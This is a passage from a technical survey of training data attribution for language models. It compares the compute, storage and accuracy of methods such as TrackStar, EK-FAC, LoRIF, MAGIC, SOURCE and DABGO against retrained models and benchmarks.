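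TrackStar's curvature fit takes little computation because it works on gradients that are already compressed, and most of the time goes to reading them. EK-FAC's fit takes more computation because it uses each layer at full width. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, building the two curvature matrices takes about 2(M² + P²) operations per token, and finding their eigenvectors adds on the order of M³ + P³. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, building the matrices takes 570 million operations per token, compared with 403 million for the gradient pass through the same layer. However, the fit needs only a sample of the data. Ruis and colleagues used 100,000 documents, which would be less than 0.03% of the passages in C4.

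At query time, reading the index takes much longer than the arithmetic. Li and colleagues loaded stored gradients at about 3 gigabytes a second in one test. At that speed, reading the C4 index from one drive would take nine hours, while a GPU could do the multiplications for all 5,415 queries in about 11 minutes. Adding queries to a batch therefore takes almost no extra time, and spreading the index over many drives saves more time than adding GPUs.

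C4 is small by current standards. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at C4's average of 438 tokens per passage, would have about 34 billion passages. With the same 65,536 numbers per passage, the index would occupy 9 petabytes, and reading it in eight hours would require about 100 drives. The gradient pass for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 500,000 GPU-hours. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the pass would cost a million dollars, which is consistent with the estimate by Choe and colleagues for a pass at pretraining scale.

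### Storing the index or streaming the corpus

Instead of building an index, one can stream the corpus without saving the training gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did. Streaming needs almost no storage and no lossy compression of the training gradients, but each new batch of queries requires another gradient pass over the corpus. *Bergson*, the library by Quirke and colleagues, supports both approaches.

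Let C_g be the cost of a gradient pass, C_s the cost of storing the index for as long as it is needed, and C_q the cost of reading and scoring it for one batch. The index becomes cheaper once the number of batches exceeds

B = (C_g + C_s) / (C_g − C_q)

If storage were free, keeping the C4 index would save money from the second batch on, because reading it takes hours on one GPU and recomputing it takes thousands of GPU-hours. At illustrative prices of $2 per GPU-hour and $20 per terabyte per month, a gradient pass costs about $10,700 and a year of storage about $23,000. The break-even number of batches, B, is 3.2, so keeping the index is cheaper from the fourth batch on.

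This result would change with a larger model but not with a larger corpus. The gradient pass and the index both grow in proportion to the number of tokens, but only the gradient pass grows with the number of parameters. The size of the index depends instead on how many numbers it keeps per passage. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the index saves money from the second batch, even with a year of storage included. For the smallest model in Chang and colleagues' study, with 154 million parameters, it takes more than 120 batches to save money. The advantage for large models will be smaller if they need more numbers per passage, as the projection tests suggested they might.

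A researcher who knows all the queries in advance can process them in a single batch and stream the corpus once. The compressed gradients of all 5,415 factual queries take up only 1.4 gigabytes, so an experiment with a fixed set of queries doesn't strictly need a permanent index. A developer investigating complaints about a deployed model does need one, because new queries keep arriving. Using four checkpoints, as LESS does, requires four gradient passes and four times the storage.

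Streaming can take far longer than the gradient pass alone. When Li and colleagues ran EK-FAC on GPT-2 with about 233,000 training sequences, scoring 487 queries took 20 hours. LoGra computed, compressed and stored gradients for the same data in less than half an hour, so most of EK-FAC's time must have gone to work beyond ordinary gradient computation, probably handling full-size gradients and moving data between the CPU and GPU. But EK-FAC had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) in the main comparison, 0.394, and stored only 2.1 gigabytes of curvature data.

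### How LoRIF shrinks the index

LoRIF, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026 and later revised, keeps the index but makes it much smaller. It starts from the same two-sided projection as LoGra, which turns each layer's gradient into a small matrix, and replaces that matrix with the product of two vectors:

G ≈ u vᵀ

Storing a 64 by 64 matrix takes 4,096 numbers, while storing the vectors u and v takes 128 in total. Power iteration, which repeats a few multiplications, finds the pair whose product best fits the matrix. If one pair isn't accurate enough, LoRIF can store several and add their products.

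One pair captured only 30% to 39% of the projected gradients' squared length in GPT-2 and OLMo-3-7B. In Apertus-70B, it captured 55% in the MLP layers and 74% in the attention layers. Li and colleagues do not attribute the difference to model size alone, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and projection size.

The saved space allows a larger projection, but a larger projection also needs a larger curvature matrix. Compressing a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs by a factor of four on each side leaves a 768 by 192 matrix with 147,456 entries. The curvature matrix for this one layer would take up 87 gigabytes, even before it is inverted.

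LoRIF avoids building that matrix. A truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of the stored gradients finds the r directions v₁ to vᵣ in which they are strongest, along with their curvatures σ₁² to σᵣ². The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix of this kind, then gives the damped inverse directly:

(Σⱼ σⱼ² vⱼvⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [I − Σⱼ (σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ)) vⱼvⱼᵀ]

Suppose λ is 1 and one of the retained directions has a curvature of 9. The term in brackets multiplies that direction by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which correctly divides it by 10. LoRIF treats the directions it doesn't retain as having no curvature and divides them by λ alone. If one of them has a curvature of 0.2, LoRIF divides it by 1 instead of 1.2, a fairly small error. Arnoldi iteration discards those directions instead.

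With 4,096 directions, the layer in the example needs 2.4 gigabytes instead of 87. LoRIF can then compute each score as

(1/λ) [g_q · g_z − Σⱼ (σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ)) (vⱼ · g_q)(vⱼ · g_z)]

where g_q and g_z are the flattened gradient matrices of the query and the training example. If both are stored as single pairs of vectors, their dot product is simply (u_q · u_z)(v_q · v_z).

Li and colleagues timed each change with 1,000 queries on GPT-2. LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. Storing each gradient matrix as one pair of vectors cut loading time about fortyfold and the total to 11 seconds. Adding the truncated SVD cut the total to 7 seconds. All of these runs used projections of the same size, so the times show the gain in speed but not the loss of accuracy.

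### Quality and cost up to 70 billion parameters

The next table includes quality scores. The scores for GPT-2 are LDS values. Retraining the larger models would take too much compute, so their scores are tail-patch scores. Query times are for 487 queries with GPT-2 and 1,000 with the other models, and index sizes are in binary gigabytes.

| Model | Method | Quality | Index size | Preparation | Time per batch |
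|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LoGra | LDS 0.312 | 575 | 37 minutes | 211 seconds |
| GPT-2 | LoRIF | LDS 0.343 | 511 | 6 hours | 287 seconds |
| GPT-2 | LoGra | LDS 0.214 | 144 | 19 minutes | 56 seconds |
| GPT-2 | LoRIF | LDS 0.207 | 17 | 48 minutes | 26 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | +0.55% | 1,639 | 68 hours | 782 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | +0.50% | 81 | 68 hours | 36 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | +0.99% | 647 | 72 hours | 470 seconds |
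| Apertus-70B | LoGra | +0.18% | 1,815 | 180 hours | 1,088 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | +0.26% | 334 | 186 hours | 223 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | +0.39% | 1,335 | 200 hours | 844 seconds |

LoRIF's most useful result is probably the middle row for OLMo-3-7B, where it nearly matched LoGra with a twentieth of the storage and query time. The highest-scoring GPT-2 version is less attractive because it takes longer than LoGra to prepare and query, and its index is only slightly smaller.

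In an ablation on GPT-2 with the larger projection, storing the full matrices gave an LDS of 0.353 and an index of 2,298 GiB. Storing one pair of vectors per matrix cut the index to 17 GiB but lowered the LDS to 0.207. LoRIF's approximation therefore loses considerable accuracy, but a 2,298 GiB index would be hard to justify for a model as small as GPT-2.

Preparation takes slightly longer than with LoGra, so total time is shorter only after enough queries. For the higher-scoring OLMo-3-7B version, the time saved on queries makes up for the extra four hours after about 46 batches of 1,000. For the highest-scoring Apertus-70B version, this takes 295 batches. Someone waiting for a single answer may care more about the time per batch.

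The large tests used fine-tuning data, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. Neither dataset covers the model's pretraining corpus, and Li and colleagues leave tests at that scale to future work. They also changed the tail-patch test by training on the top examples as one batch, with 8 examples for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, so the percentages are not comparable between these two models or with TrackStar's results on C4.

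If the same compression worked for TrackStar's 64 by 64 matrices, the C4 index would shrink by a factor of 32, from 95.7 terabytes to 3, and one drive could read it in about 17 minutes. The index for 15 trillion tokens would go from 9 petabytes to 280 terabytes. Li and colleagues say their method is compatible with TrackStar, but it is unclear how much accuracy would be lost. TrackStar combines four layers in each matrix, so a single pair of vectors might approximate it less well.

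### Timings from two libraries

Other savings come from better software. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that chooses between two exact ways of representing a gradient. It keeps either the full weight gradient or the layer's inputs and output gradients for each token, which together determine the weight gradient.

For a passage of T tokens, the second form has T(M + P) numbers, while the full gradient has M × P. In the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the second form is smaller for any passage under 3,277 tokens. But comparing two passages in this form requires comparing every token in one with every token in the other, which takes about T²(M + P) operations. With 512-token passages, building the full gradients takes less compute once there are about seven queries. dattri-LLM estimates the compute for both options at each layer and uses the one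 that needs less, which doesn't change the scores. In tests on a 410-million-parameter model, this method was at most 2.8% slower than the faster of the two fixed options.

Liu and colleagues then compared their library with three others on four H200 GPUs. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences each library processed per second with EK-FAC. A dash means the test did not fit in the available memory.

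| Library | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 337 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 49.9 | 24.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Bergson | 2.9 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Kronfluence | 8.3 | – | – | – |

The dattri-LLM paper reports an average speedup of 3.2 times over the fastest competing library across all the methods it tested. The gap between dattri-LLM and Bergson in the table is much larger, mainly because the two libraries ran different calculations. dattri-LLM and LogIX, the library by Choe and colleagues, used compressed gradients, while Bergson and Kronfluence fitted curvature at full size. Each run also covered only 512 training sequences, so the curvature fit took up a far larger share of the run than it would over a real corpus.

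A fairer test used equal batch sizes. With one query and uncompressed EK-FAC on the 410-million-parameter model, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds, Bergson 278 and Kronfluence 347. For gradient dot products, which need no curvature fit, compressed runs with dattri-LLM and Bergson differed by at most two seconds. Better software therefore seems to give only a modest advantage when the libraries run the same computation.

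At the speed in the table, running compressed EK-FAC over C4's 160 billion tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 43 days on the four GPUs, or 4,100 GPU-hours. With 110 billion parameters, it would take about 62,000 GPU-hours. More GPUs should shorten the run almost in proportion, because separate groups can process different parts of the corpus without communicating. Quirke and colleagues tested gradient collection on up to 16 A100 GPUs and models of up to 12 billion parameters, but with only 10 million tokens, one sixteen-thousandth of C4.

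Memory limits which methods can run. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could use Bergson to compute gradient dot products for models with up to 72 billion parameters, but could run EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion. Compression also reduces memory use. At 3 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues measured 12.9 gigabytes for compressed EK-FAC in dattri-LLM and 90.8 gigabytes for the full version in Bergson.

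Bergson also includes MAGIC, which calculates influence by backpropagating a query's loss through the entire training run. For N training steps, the original algorithm needs computation proportional to N log N and disk space proportional to log N. Quirke and colleagues added a version that reduces the computation to N but needs disk space proportional to √N. Ignoring constant factors, Chang and colleagues' 187,000-step run would require about 430 saved states. These would take up about 41 terabytes if each held 8 billion parameters and Adam's two moments at four bytes per number. A new query also requires another backward pass through all of training, which is a larger obstacle than storage. When Liu and colleagues tried MAGIC, 64 queries took 21 minutes for a GPT-2 run of only 16 steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on a 183-gigabyte GPU.

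### The gradient pass that remains

LoRIF and faster software can greatly reduce an index's storage and query time, but neither removes the need to compute the gradients. The table shows whether each approach reduces compute, storage or query time.

| Approach | Cost it removes or reduces | Main remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with streaming | Inverting the full Hessian, storing training gradients | A gradient pass for every batch of queries |
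| LoGra and TrackStar | Repeated gradient passes | One gradient pass, a large index to store and read |
| LoRIF | Most of the storage and reading, the full curvature matrix | One gradient pass |
| Approximate search in Bergson | Comparing a query with every stored gradient | One gradient pass, storage |
| Collecting gradients during training | The separate gradient pass | Storage, some slowing of training |

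Approximate search groups similar gradients so that it can compare a query with only some of them. It can miss proponents, so it is better suited to browsing than to claims about which passages had the most influence.

A gradient pass can skip some of the operations used in training. Compression methods like LoGra never use the full weight gradients, so the software doesn't need to compute them. In theory, this removes two of the six operations per parameter, but the measured savings are smaller. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary gradient capture took 7% to 19% longer than a version that skips this step. Truncating long texts reduces the computation further, but the text removed has no effect on the scores. Li and colleagues cut their examples to 1,024 or 512 tokens.

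Developers can save gradients while the model trains. Quirke and colleagues estimate that collecting them slows training by 17%. Over two epochs of C4, the extra computation would be about a third of what a separate pass takes. However, the saved gradients come from thousands of versions of the model, so they do not form an index for the final one. They are better suited to methods such as TracIn, which also need the query's gradients from the earlier checkpoints.

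## Testing influence scores against retrained models

The most direct test of an influence score is to remove training data, train the model again and compare the result with the score's prediction. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model takes too much compute for this, but researchers have run the test on fine-tuned models and on small models they pretrained themselves. Some of the tests also cover unrolling, a family of methods that follow each example's effect through the actual training run.

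### Differentiating through the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model. Unrolling treats the training run as one calculation and finds how its result depends on each training example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed this dependence exactly in *MAGIC*.

Give a training example a weight w that multiplies its loss whenever it appears in a batch. Ordinary training corresponds to w = 1, and w = 0 removes the example. If f(w) is the query's loss at the end of training, the predicted loss without the example is

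f(0) ≈ f(1) − df/dw

To predict the effect of removing several examples, one subtracts the derivative for each. MAGIC computes the derivatives in four steps:

1. Train the model and save some of its states along the way. Each state includes the parameters and the optimizer's moments.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state.
3. Go back one training step. For each example in that step's batch, compute how a small change in its weight would have changed the query's loss.
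4. Convert the gradient so that it refers to the earlier state, and repeat from step 3 until the start of training.

One backward pass scores every training example for one query.

For example, take a model with one parameter θ that starts at 0, a loss of half the squared distance to each data point, and a learning rate of 0.5. Training on the number 6 moves θ to 3, and training on the number 2 then moves it to 2.5. The derivative of θ with respect to the weight of the 6 is 3 after the first step. The second step moves θ halfway to 2, which halves the derivative to 1.5. Without the 6, θ would end at 1, so the true difference is also 1.5. TracIn would attribute the full movement of 3 to the 6, because it ignores how later steps change the effect of an earlier one.

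Ilyas and Engstrom remove training noise by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the batches, so only the data changes between runs. They call this single-model attribution because it concerns how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the query's loss. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so developers may have to adjust them. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then don't cover the data used in those steps.

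MAGIC's predictions were very accurate where these conditions held. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data and repeated the run many times with a random 1% of the data removed. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods scored about 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

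MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because the error of the linear approximation grows as more data is removed. Any method that adds up a fixed score for each example would have the same problem.

Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query to an image classifier, this was less than TRAK or EK-FAC needed. With this method, the 5,415 queries in Chang and colleagues' search of C4 would take as much compute as at least 16,000 pretraining runs, while TrackStar needs one gradient pass for all of them.

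### Approximating the run in segments

SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduces the resources this requires by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and the examples' gradients as constant within each one. It then needs only a few checkpoints, six in the paper's experiments, and can use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

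The calculation is easiest to follow in a single direction with curvature c. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies any existing shift in the parameters by (1 − ηc) and adds a new push from the example's gradient. If c and the gradient stay constant, the pushes from K steps add up to the gradient multiplied by

(1 − (1 − ηc)ᴷ) / c

An influence function would multiply the gradient by 1/c, and a plain dot product would treat every direction alike. Suppose η is 0.1 and K is 1,000. In a steep direction with c = 1, the factor is 1, the same as 1/c. In a flat direction with c = 0.001, the factor is about 95, whereas 1/c is 1,000, because a thousand steps are too few for the parameters to move that far. The factor there is close to ηK = 100, the value one gets by ignoring curvature. The formula therefore behaves like an influence function in steep directions and like TracIn in flat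 ones.

SOURCE combines the segments in order. An example's effect in an early segment is multiplied by (1 − ηc)ᴷ during each later one, so it fades quickly in steep directions and persists in flat ones. SOURCE can therefore distinguish an example used at the start of training from one used at the end, which an influence function cannot do. SOURCE also applies to models trained in several stages on different data.

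The approximation is inexact because gradients and curvature change within a segment. Wang and colleagues point out that SOURCE also assumes the two are independent. Applying SOURCE to C4 with six checkpoints would require six gradient passes, or about three times the compute of the original two-epoch training run, plus six curvature fits.

### Four methods and 400 retrained models

Quirke and colleagues compared these methods with EK-FAC and TrackStar in *Bergson*, their attribution library. They followed Ilyas and Engstrom in fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual losses for 50 queries, with 95% confidence intervals for the LDS.

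| Method | Part of training used | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | Final model | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 |

The squared Pearson correlation is the share of the variation between retrained models that a method's scores account for. This share is 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar.

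Part of MAGIC's lead comes from the choice of target. MAGIC differentiates one particular run, with its own batch order, while the other methods estimate something closer to an average over possible runs. Even a perfect estimate of that average would score below 1 against runs that all share one order. MAGIC would almost certainly not have reached 0.983 if each retraining run had shuffled its data differently. If each subset is retrained only once, the training noise that Vary and colleagues measured for a small language model would limit even a perfect method to a correlation of about 0.85. The choice of target seems unlikely to explain most of MAGIC's lead, but its exact share is unclear.

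TrackStar compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers per weight matrix, whereas EK-FAC used no compression. Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's lower score consistent with that compression. Unit normalisation may also have contributed, because it discards the size of each gradient.

A fine-tuning test is useful for comparing approximations because it checks every method against the same retrained models. It is less informative about pretraining, for three reasons. First, fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the runs can diverge much less and smoothness is easier to achieve. Second, fine-tuning is short, and Deng and colleagues found that prediction errors can grow as training gets longer. Third, the scores cover only the fine-tuning data, so they don't measure how pretraining passages influenced GPT-2. MAGIC's high scores therefore may not carry over to pretraining. The low scores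 for EK-FAC and TrackStar are more worrying, because predicting the effect of pretraining data should generally be harder.

Unrolling has also worked on a larger model. Quirke and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about that subject. They trained only a small set of added parameters, for about 1,000 steps. They used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Repeating the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

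### Pretraining without a phenomenon or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on pretraining itself, using models small enough to train several times. They chose a property that a model might learn, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every sentence that their filters identified as displaying it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. If only the model trained on the full corpus passed a test of the property, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

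They studied four grammatical phenomena, each tested with pairs of sentences in which one is wrong:

- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars" against "There are all cars".
- **Reflexive pronouns:** "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself".
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?".
- **Negative polarity items**, words that normally need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore".

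They also tested each fact with three templates and counted it as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first with all three. The models used the GPT-2 architecture. Those trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million parameters, and those trained on more had 356 million. The training corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, all from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Because Common Corpus supported few of the facts, they also trained the Wikipedia model described earlier.

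The attribution methods were TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim. All three used compressed gradients and unit normalisation. GradSim is the cosine similarity of those gradients, with no curvature correction. For each pair, each method ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences have in common.

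The table shows the results for the largest corpus and for Wikipedia. "Lost" counts the test items that only the full model got right, and "gained" counts those that only the filtered model got right. Recovery is the share of the top ten sentences that had the removed property, averaged over the lost items, for the best of the three methods.

| Property removed | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | Lost | Gained | Best recovery |
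|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim was usually the weakest, which supports correcting for curvature. The exception was wh-islands, where GradSim recovered 37% and TrackStar only 15%. The version of TrackStar tested was not quite the original method, because it left out the optimizer's second moments.

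The columns for lost and gained items suggest a reason for the poor results on facts. Filtering cannot directly teach a model a fact, yet the filtered Wikipedia model learned 158 facts that the full model missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to interference between answers. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw can make the model more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The models also trained on their sentences in different orders, which may have contributed. If indirect effects caused this many gains, they probably also caused many of the 261 losses, and for those there may have been no removed sentence to find. Recovery was highest for quantifiers and fairly high for negative polarity items, where there were almost no gains. With only six cases, this pattern could be a coincidence.

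The definition of a correct retrieval was also strict for facts. The filter removed sentences that mentioned either entity if that entity was rare, but only sentences that mentioned both counted as correct. Some sentences counted as failures may therefore have been ones the filtered model needed.

BM25's results depended heavily on which words the query and the source shared. It recovered 100% of the sentences for reflexive pronouns, because a search for "himself" finds sentences containing "himself", and it matched the best gradient method on wh-islands. It did worse on the other phenomena and on facts. For facts, subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves BM25 with only the name of the answer to search for, and it did much better without the subtraction. Shared words also mattered in the DATE-LM benchmark of Jiao and colleagues, where BM25 found half as much as gradient cosine once the names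 no longer matched.

Gradient methods also relied on particular words to some extent. For the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved contained the same pronoun as the query. Retrieved sentences that lacked the removed property were often still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but links a boy to a masculine pronoun.

For facts, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to unit normalisation. If every token's gradient has length one and is orthogonal to the others, a single name accounts for 0.58 of the length of a three-token sentence's gradient, but only 0.20 in a sentence of 24 tokens, about the average in their Wikipedia corpus. The same mention therefore scores almost three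 times as high in the shorter sentence. Normalisation fixes the preference for long web passages that Chang and colleagues found, but it creates a preference for short sentences when single sentences are ranked.

The implementation also affected the rankings. K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had correlations of at least 0.97, so the eigenvalue correction made little difference. How the curvature was applied mattered more. Storing low-rank query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, produced rankings that had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressing the corrected training gradients. The share of correct sentences in the top ten still differed by at most six percentage points. This check covered only 16 pairs per phenomenon, but it suggests that two versions of a method can retrieve the same kind of sentence while ranking individual sentences differently.

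The study's main limits are its scale and its single random seed. Grosse and colleagues found more abstract connections in larger models, so the results for a 356-million-parameter model may not apply to much larger ones. The attribution methods searched a sample of 5 million sentences and may have missed more influential ones outside it. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the wh-island filter selected had the structure, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. The recovery figure for wh-islands is therefore much less certain than the one for quantifiers, where the filter's precision was 93%.

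### Attribution in the reverse direction

DABGO, an attribution method by Berdoz and colleagues, estimates how training on the query would change a training passage's loss, rather than how training on the passage would change the query's loss. The query is a text that the model has generated. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It then computes every training passage's loss under both copies and ranks passages by the absolute difference.

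The steps are divided by the Fisher information, approximated by its diagonal. For small steps of total size α, the difference between the two losses is therefore roughly

2α ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(q)

which is an influence score with a diagonal curvature matrix, up to a constant. The practical difference is that DABGO needs no gradients for the training passages, only their losses. Computing the two losses takes about two-thirds as much computation as a gradient. But the altered models are specific to one query, so a new query requires another scan of the whole corpus. Taking the absolute value also discards whether a passage made the text more or less likely.

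In the test on Wikipedia text described earlier, training on DABGO's top ten passages changed the probability of the generated sentences by 77.7%, compared with 57.0% for BM25, the best of the other methods. BM25 did better when the test used only the top passage. Using both copies in DABGO seems to help. With three passages, the change was 22.5% using only the copy that made the text more likely, 83.4% using only the other copy, and 101.2% using both.

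Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a small model, first trained on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg, after removing the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest for each of four generated sentences. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on those sentences more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. The result agrees with their other tests, but four sentences are too few to establish that DABGO is generally more accurate.

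### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Developers may care less about the exact ranking than about whether they can use it to change a model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies, including *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Zhe Li, Wei Zhao, Yige Li and Jun Sun, 2025), found that deleting or upweighting influential examples often had little more effect than doing the same to random ones.

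Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores had identified the wrong examples or whether changing an example's weight is a weak intervention. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to score each training example's influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive influence, which they called helpful, and the 2.5% with the most negative, which they called harmful. They then retrained each model with the selected examples deleted, doubled in weight or rewritten. Rewriting kept the question but replaced the response with one that abstained, or with one that answered when it should have abstained. All runs used the same data order.

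Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples reliably shifted abstention in the intended direction, usually by more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark of such requests. A higher score means a safer model, and the unmodified model scored 0.792.

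| Change to the selected examples | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting helpful examples had the same tiny effect on the benchmark score as deleting harmful ones. If the influence scores were right, the first deletion should have lowered the benchmark score and the second should have raised it. On HarmBench, a second benchmark, doubling the weight of helpful examples lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.816, and doubling the weight of harmful ones raised it to 0.863.

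Rewriting worked much better, but it does not show that the scores are accurate predictions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rewritten example has a different gradient, so its effect is not what the influence score estimated. The experiment does show that the ranking finds examples related to the behaviour, though not in every case, since teaching the model to comply on random examples lowered the score in the table almost as much as doing so on the helpful ones. Rewriting the helpful examples to teach refusal also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

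Deletion may have failed for at least two reasons. The influence scores may be wrong, as EK-FAC's low LDS in the GPT-2 test would suggest. The remaining 97.5% of the data may also have contained enough similar examples for the model to learn the same behaviour.

### Different runs and redundant examples

These results also raise doubt about using the leave-one-out effect as the target of attribution, because it is sensitive to randomness in training. A passage might raise the probability of an answer in one run and lower it in another.

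In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data, rather than predicting the output of one retrained model. Suppose five runs that include a passage give an answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and five runs without it give 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the average leave-one-out effect is zero. But most runs with the passage give the answer a very high or very low probability, while runs without it stay near 0.5, and a distributional method can detect this kind of influence.

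Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss is convex. In the one-direction formula for SOURCE, for example, the factor approaches 1/c as the number of steps grows. The result gives a second justification for using influence functions on neural networks, besides the proximal Bregman response function. However, it applies only in the limit, and the flat directions of a large model may be very far from that limit when pretraining stops.

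Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the randomness. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know why a deployed model gave a certain answer is asking about one training run, while a developer choosing data for the next model wants to know what usually happens across runs. A perfect single-model method would serve both, because developers could average its predictions over many seeds, but a method that predicts only the average cannot recover the behaviour of a particular model. Averaging requires several training runs, though, and developers of large models normally have only one.

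Neither approach solves the problem of redundant passages. Quirke and colleagues note that all the methods in their library assume that removing a set of examples has roughly the sum of their individual effects. That assumption fails in the earlier example of two hundred passages that state the same fact, and the usual LDS test can miss the failure. A random half of the corpus still contains about a hundred of the passages, so every retrained model may learn the fact, and the test would not measure the effect of removing all of them.

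In principle, the Shapley value handles redundancy by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the other data, which divides the credit among the two hundred passages. Computing it exactly would require a training run for every subset, which is infeasible even for small datasets. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided the problem by removing an entire category of sentences, but this only works when researchers know in advance which sentences belong together.

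## From single documents to regions of the corpus

In 2026, several research groups added up influence scores over many documents to try to find which parts of a corpus support a behaviour.

Averaging reduces random error. If each document's score has an independent error of size 1, the average over 10,000 documents has an error of 0.01. Average scores for groups of documents could therefore be informative even where individual rankings are unreliable, as they were when two ways of applying the same curvature ordered sentences quite differently. But averaging does not remove an error that the documents share. If unit normalisation favours short texts, a category full of short texts will score too high no matter how many one averages.

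The other reason to group documents is redundancy, because a behaviour that many passages support may not depend on any single one.

### Attribution decay in image models

The best evidence that this happens comes from image generators. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They asked how much a generated image would change if the model had been trained without a given image, or without all the images of a given person or by a given artist. They call the largest such change the image's counterfactual radius. A small radius means that no single source was needed to produce roughly the same image.

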